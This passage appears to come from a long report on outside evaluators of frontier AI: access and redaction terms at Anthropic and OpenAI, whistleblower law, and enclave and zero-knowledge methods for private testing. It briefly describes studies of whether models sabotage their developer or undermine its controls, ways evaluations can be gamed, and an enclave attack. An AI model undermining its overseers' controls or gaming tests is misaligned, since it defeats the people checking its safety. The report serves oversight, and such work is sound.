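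A company that gives an evaluator access may still control what the evaluator publishes. With a veto, it can block the whole report, while redaction leaves the rest available to readers. A right to delay publication can be almost as powerful as a veto, because a warning about a model is much less useful once a newer model has replaced it. The company may also be able to end the evaluation early or change its scope, and unless the contract says otherwise, the evaluator may be unable to explain what happened.

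### METR's verdict on five redactions

In 2025, METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For the first review, according to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

The following year METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer or users in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version but gave METR the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were right, whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

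Anthropic had labelled four of the five redacted passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought the label on the fifth, "public safety reasons", should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought publishing any of the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

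California's SB 53 does not require this kind of check. Readers of the public report could learn from someone who had seen the missing text that little of importance had been left out, and Anthropic did not have to reveal the text.

But METR judged only what Anthropic had cut from the report, not what it had left out from the start. METR asked more than two dozen questions but did not assess whether the answers belonged in the public version. Some of the answers were informative. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks to see whether they rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand, and METR's review made this public.

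Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but METR was free to say throughout that it was working on one, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic's only redaction was to have METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about how training had changed since the previous model. Anthropic also revised its own report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

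In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey, among other things. Anthropic evidently did not use its powers to suppress that criticism.

OpenAI also redacted METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. METR's Sato said in an online comment that the missing material included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report, and that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. METR depends on companies for future access, which might make it reluctant to criticise their redactions, so METR's verdicts on them are weaker evidence than those of a reviewer the company could not exclude.

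### Anthropic's employee-like access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team now had "employee-like" access. Anthropic compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside a bank. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power or training, was commercially sensitive. An evaluator could instead study that information and publish its reasoned conclusions.

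Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It gave up its veto over their reports but kept the right to redact them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

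The change did not apply to work already under way. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published under the old terms five days after the announcement. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their work, though it made no redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, drew on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models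 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

This time the redactions mattered, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was slowing the research down. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check how the evidence led METR to its conclusions.

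Besides facing redactions, METR was unable to finish a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company that promised to spend heavily on safety might find that figure embarrassing as well as commercially sensitive, and outsiders cannot tell which concern weighed more in the decision.

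Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing (White 2026).

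Anthropic has some reason to treat a parliamentary committee differently from an evaluator, because MPs have legal immunity for what they say in Parliament and Anthropic could not sue one who revealed a secret there. That objection would not apply to a second evaluator bound by the same kind of contract as METR. The second evaluator could check METR's reading of the evidence and publish only whether it agreed.

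METR did publish criticism elsewhere. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day as the acceleration study, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside researchers "employee level" access too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the information OpenAI considers necessary for a particular assessment,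 which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal such attempts (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

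Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, perhaps in the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule helps keep rumours out of Apollo's reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can use from talking to staff, which is one of the main benefits of working inside the company.

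Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff assess OpenAI's tests for deception and other misbehaviour. OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

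Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The public therefore learns least about the models that outsiders cannot test. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the wider OpenAI organisation.

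METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model and records of its misbehaviour. A second METR assessment, agreed only preliminarily, would test OpenAI's monitoring.

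Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will publish findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a consultant than an auditor. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

| Arrangement | Who can veto publication | Who can redact | Who can delay |
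|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, earlier reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, while it reviews the draft |
| Anthropic and METR, employee-like access | Nobody | Anthropic, for non-public information | Anthropic, while it reviews the draft |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Nobody, but OpenAI can withhold confirmation of what staff say | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |
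| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, for results on internal-only models | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request a delay |
| OpenAI with METR and with Goodfire | Nobody | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |

Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that the promise has not been kept, at least for its own pilot, in which it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

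As written, Anthropic's redaction right may be the broader of the two because, unlike Apollo's agreement, it has no stated exception for unfavourable findings. OpenAI limits what assessors see, while Anthropic showed METR a great deal and then removed much of it from the report. The results could be similar for the public, but an evaluator who has seen more can give a better-informed verdict and say how much the missing evidence mattered.

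### Money and future access

METR and Transluce accepted no payment for this work at Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, which avoids the problem of an auditor who fears losing a paying client. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs.

The evaluators still need companies to invite them back, however, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

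Evaluators and AI developers also recruit from the same small group of specialists. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, then received and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that member's work. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

### What auditors would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants verify company accounts. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could benefit from such a system.

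The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At level 2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

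Auditors would need information including model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic dropped the last of these from METR's assessment. To protect secrets, a company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises under a stricter agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company would not show to any auditor, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary. The public would get a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full one.

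Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a major update. To stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, they propose standard contract terms and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

Goyal and colleagues tested the common assumption that more access to a model always makes a better audit. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large a probe it could use to analyse the results. A probe is a small neural network trained on examples where the right answer is known, and its size stands in for the auditor's computing power. The researchers then looked for combinations of these resources that gave equally good audits. For example, if 500 extra queries made up for not seeing inside the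 model, an auditor could make those queries instead of looking inside.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size, in parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to the model's internals |
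| Detect lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

Queries matter most for the first task. Suppose a model approves 60% of loan applicants in one group and 45% in another. An auditor who tests 50 applicants from each group will typically misestimate the gap of 15 percentage points by about 10 points. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about one point, even though the auditor still knows nothing about the model's internals.

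In the second task, the developer is cheating. If it reports answers that belong to other questions, asking more questions may only produce more false answers. Access to internal layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, was decisive, and the early layers helped most. For detecting lies, access to one layer was crucial, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly. When the probe faced kinds of lies it had not been trained on, more computing power improved its performance, but more access did not always do so.

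These results can help negotiators decide what access to exchange. A developer that will not expose its weights could offer a discrimination auditor more queries instead, but this substitute would not work for an auditor who suspects the developer of faking answers. However, two of the three experiments used tiny models, and none measured the value of documents or staff interviews, which METR relied on at Anthropic. An evaluator looking for a missing safety procedure would gain little from knowing how many queries can replace access to internal layers.

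### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but the terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, reverse engineering the model or collecting its answers in bulk. A safety researcher may need to do all three, and a company that dislikes the research can close the account.

Reid Southen, a film concept artist, investigated the image generator Midjourney with the scientist Gary Marcus. Southen showed that simple prompts could make it produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account, then banned another he opened to continue the work. Trade secret law gave the company little reason to object, since he was testing a product on open sale, but the company could still obstruct his work because it controlled the accounts.

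Researchers may also fear being sued or prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop companies from suing, and it was written with security flaws in mind, so a study of whether a chatbot treats racial groups differently may not qualify.

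In 2024 Shayne Longpre and more than twenty co-authors proposed a legal and technical safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules on reporting flaws. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies deciding who qualified. The second promise matters because a researcher who is protected from lawsuits still cannot do the work without an account.

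Companies can fairly object that a researcher and an attacker may send the same prompts. A rival distilling a model might also claim to be studying it. Brundage and colleagues try to meet this objection by limiting protection to auditors and researchers who follow established practices, and by keeping some liability so that careless testers are not immune. If researchers registered in advance, a company could more easily tell them from attackers and rivals, but it would also know who was investigating it.

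The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already gives outside evaluators limited protection. Developers that signed its safety chapter agree to give a suitable number of them free access to their most capable models. These developers also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving other users' private data alone. Developers can normally delay publication of evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. But each developer sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, so a critic it does not select may not benefit.

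### Employees and the trade secret immunity

Employees can learn about a danger years before any outside evaluator arrives. Their contracts typically forbid them from revealing confidential information, even after they leave, and the company could also sue them for trade secret misappropriation.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It also covers including the secret in a court filing made under seal.

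Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot claim extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the worker who signed the agreement. The immunity covers any individual, so it should also protect an evaluator's staff who find evidence of a crime while working at an AI company.

The immunity does not always end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who took boxes of documents and gave them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the facts did not yet show that he had used the documents only to report wrongdoing. A whistleblower may therefore have to pay for part of a lawsuit before getting the protection. The statute also refers only to trade secret law,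 so it does not expressly prevent a claim for breach of contract, although courts often refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from reporting crimes.

The federal immunity's largest gap is that it does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. Suppose an engineer discovers that the model with the biology filter still gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. If her employer has told the public otherwise, it may have violated SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. She could give California's attorney general the test results and, if needed to explain the problem, the details of the filter. If the company had published only vague assurances, she might be unable to identify any violation, and the immunity would then not apply. A vague safety framework can thus weaken protection for the company's own staff. The immunity never covers disclosures to a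 journalist, however serious the danger.

### OpenAI's former exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

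Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back shares and was embarrassed by it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat. The company released most former employees from the ban on criticism and removed the ban from its standard exit documents.

A confidentiality agreement protects commercially valuable information. Trade secret law could not have justified a ban on criticism, which also covers opinions and facts that are already public. Such a ban could have silenced a former employee who wanted to say only that a company's published safety plan was inadequate.

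That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked that staff be free to go public if those channels failed, while protecting trade secrets where possible.

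### Protection under SB 53 and European law

SB 53 extends protection to some reports of dangers that break no law. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting one. It must also let them report violations of SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

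The engineer who found that the biology filter did not work could therefore report the danger even if her employer had broken no law. If the company fired her, she would have to show that her report contributed to its decision. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Suing her for revealing the filter's details to the attorney general would probably count as retaliation too.

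Large developers must also accept anonymous internal reports from these employees, tell them each month how the investigation is going, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

SB 53's protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard the same test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal activity and has an exception for trade secrets. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, so SB 53 does not protect them. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so this part of the law would usually not cover an employee worried about a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

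European law protects more people and, in some cases, public disclosure. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to reports of violations of that Act. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a channel for confidential and anonymous reports. The Directive also covers reports of conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, which an engineer may find easier to show than a violation.

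A whistleblower who meets the Directive's conditions may reveal a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to expose the violation. She can normally go public only after authorities have failed to act within three months, or six in some cases. She can do so sooner if the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or if she has good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. American trade secret immunity has no equivalent provision for going public. Most frontier developers employ their researchers mainly in the US, where staff could not count on the Directive to protect their jobs.

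### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law involving AI. It would also protect those who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House.

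Workers could report to their managers, regulators, the US attorney general or Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue if the department did not decide in time. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. A company could not make workers waive these rights in an employment contract or force them into private arbitration.

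The bill would cover more jobs than SB 53 does and would not be limited to catastrophic risks. Companies might object that "substantial and specific danger" is vague enough to cover an ordinary disagreement about safety. The same phrase has appeared for decades in the federal law that protects government employees who report dangers to public health or safety, so courts would have precedents. The bill was still pending in early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

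## Technical ways to test a model without revealing it

When an outside evaluator tests a model under contract, the developer has to trust the evaluator to keep what it sees secret. The evaluator usually sends its questions to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to keep them. Several technical methods can replace part of this trust with something each side can check.

### The mutual privacy problem

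*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the problem by comparing what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private with what the other needs. The problem arises when the evaluator needs information for its work that the owner wants to keep private. It is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private.

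A model's owner wants to keep its weights, training data and training methods secret, while the evaluator wants to hide the test questions because a developer that has them can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, may also be dangerous to circulate.

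Evaluators may have reason to hide even their scoring method. If a developer knows that an evaluator counts only how many dangerous requests a model refuses, it can build a model that refuses almost everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the cars pollute more the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

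The model's owner wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to read the evaluator's queries, but this reveals the test. Telling the owner more about a test can also improve it. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this point but think evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access to the model.

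### Structured access

Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the evaluator a special interface. The interface might show the probability of each possible next word, or let the evaluator run their own analysis code alongside the model. The developer can see everything the evaluator sends. In one such design, which Andrew Trask and co-authors proposed in 2023, the developer must read and approve the evaluator's code before it runs.

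Richer outputs, such as next-word probabilities, make test results more precise, but an evaluator can also use them to work out hidden facts about the model, such as the width of its internal layers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a contract could forbid evaluators from doing this.

The evaluator has less protection for its test questions. Some companies promise "zero data retention", but *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers have no evidence that the software works as promised. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run models for customers, including on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such companies, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 only on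 a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

Evaluators already use developers' interfaces to test frontier models, so this method needs no new technology.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer sends in the model's weights, and the evaluator sends in the test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and erases the rest.

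Both sides need to know what software the chip is running before they send it anything. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them and uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Each side compares the signed hash with the hash of the software it agreed to, a check called remote attestation. When the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and publish a warning if the hashes differ.

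This would be enough if both sides could read all the code, but the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal the test. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding and multiplying numbers, and none that could send data out.

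A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested this kind of system on GPT-2, a small public model, with five rows from a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect valuable secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, and the evaluator AVERI supplied questions that no model had ever processed, from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model on its own private questions. Trask and colleagues, citing figures from Nvidia, put the computing overhead below 5%. They do not report how the model scored.

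The pilot fell short of the ideal in two ways. Google could not rewrite all of its proprietary code using open-source functions, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had checked. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the attestation. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud operator and the chipmaker not colluding against the user. AVERI had to trust Google more than an enclave usually requires, although the scheme is partly meant to protect evaluators from the developer.

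The hardware's protections can also be broken. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts signing keys from enclaves using cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre. An evaluator would be safer with a machine that neither side controls.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did. The largest models also need many linked chips, and no one has yet run a double-blind test on such a cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special devices that could also prove a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

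### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment fixes a secret without revealing it. The developer combines its weights with a random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. The developer cannot later claim to have used different weights, because their hash would not match. The random number matters most for short secrets. Suppose a developer uses a score threshold to filter dangerous biology out of its training data. If it committed to that threshold without adding a random number, a rival could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 until it found the match.

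A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer can use one to show that the model behind a published commitment gave a particular answer to a particular question. The developer turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations between whole numbers and commits to every value in them. The proof then combines the equations using random numbers that the developer cannot choose, so a false equation will almost certainly be detected. The evaluator learns the answer but nothing about the weights. It has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but it does not have to trust a chipmaker.

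Zero-knowledge proofs can stop a developer from secretly swapping models, but they don't hide the evaluator's questions, because the developer has to read a question to answer it. Only an enclave or a trusted intermediary can also keep the test private.

The computation needed for such proofs has fallen quickly. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for smaller models and compares it with FlashProve.

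| System | Model | Measured cost | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or about 6 cents | No: about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as a normal server takes to read it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range. A provider could prove only a random sample of replies. If each proof cost 80 times as much as the reply, proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total cost of the replies. Proofs of this kind could also help check whether developers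 comply with limits on the pace of AI development, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

According to Solberg, FlashProve normally checks only one token per proof, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. In two samples of text, that version's preferred next token differed from the usual model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Unless the provider serves the whole-number version to its customers, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one they use.

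Spot checks take less computation than verifying the whole calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation before it learns which pieces the verifier will inspect. If it faked a fraction σ of the work and the verifier checks k random pieces, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. Ten checks would catch a provider that faked half the work 99.9% of the time, but one that faked a tenth only 65% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a calculation by Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, though each check reveals some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes sampled proofs for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

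Song applies spot checks to the model as providers serve it, with a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work without violating the guarantee. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of up to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but on a sample of 512 tokens, while a frontier model may train on more than ten trillion tokens.

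### A worked example

Suppose the developer with the biology filter wants to show that its new model knows little about making pathogens, and an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions on the subject. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and the evaluator publishes one to its questions and scoring program.
2. Both check the enclave's attestation and then send in their secrets.
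3. The enclave hashes what it receives and stops if either hash differs from the published commitment.
4. It runs the test and signs a record that contains both commitments, the hash of its software and the result, say 12 dangerous answers out of 1,000.
5. After release, the machines that serve customers also run as enclaves and attest to the hash of their weights, which anyone can compare with the record.

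For the last step, the developer could instead supply zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen replies. *TOPLOC*, an option that needs less computation, stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its published tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision. Verifying a fingerprint requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator could use *TOPLOC* only with an enclave that holds them.

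The developer must submit the exact version it will sell. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash and sometimes the answers. A hidden system prompt or a program that blocks certain replies can also change what customers see, even if the weights stay the same. Song's commitment therefore covers the weights, hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing each word.

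Even if every step works, the record does not show that the test was good. In Bicakci's example of a public agency that uses AI to score grant applications, attestation can show that the right model applied the right scoring rules to an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair. Similarly, the 12 dangerous answers might seem reassuring only because the questions were badly chosen, or because the model refuses direct questions but would help someone who approached the subject gradually. To measure what a model knows, an evaluator needs a version without trained refusals, and a hash cannot show whether the evaluator has one.

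The developer could also have tested many versions and published only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues that found one leading laboratory had tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard before publishing the top scorer. A signed record of the best result would be genuine but misleading. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing to log every test publicly, including those the model failed.

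Because the questions stay secret, outsiders cannot judge the test themselves. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators instead. The record also does not show whether the filter produced the result or whether the developer uses a more dangerous model internally.

### The case against secrecy in computer security

Computer security specialists have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design, since the enemy might capture it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, 2025) apply this tradition to AI. They concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws before attackers do.

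The main example is anonymised data. Companies and public bodies used to release census, film-rating and other records that they believed nobody could trace to individuals. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, researchers traced some of these records to individuals and published their methods. Organisations had heard warnings about this risk before, but became more careful only after these demonstrations.

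The argument applies well to the biology filter. Biologists who saw the list of exempt journals might notice that one publishes detailed methods for modifying viruses, a flaw that may go uncorrected if the list stays secret.

The security argument for publishing a system's design applies less well to model weights. A cipher's user can publish the design, keep a short key secret and change the key if it leaks. A model's weights contain both the workings of the system and most of its value, and a developer cannot replace them cheaply if they leak. A software company can also send its customers a patch, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

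Training data is another difficulty because a model's behaviour depends on it, whereas most software is separate from the private data it handles. Hall and colleagues note that publishing the data could expose private material, and that even partial access to the weights can reveal some of it. They also know of no good parallel in security for a test that becomes less useful once people know its contents.

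Companies in the security industry also warned that openness would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. Hall and colleagues observe that the industry became more open anyway and does not seem to have suffered much. That is better evidence for publishing safety methods and known flaws than for publishing weights, which are most of what an AI developer has to sell.

In a well-designed double-blind test, anyone can inspect the mechanism and only the weights, questions and keys are secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's rule. By that standard, the unchecked Google code was the weakest part of the 2026 pilot.

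### Legal worries that remain

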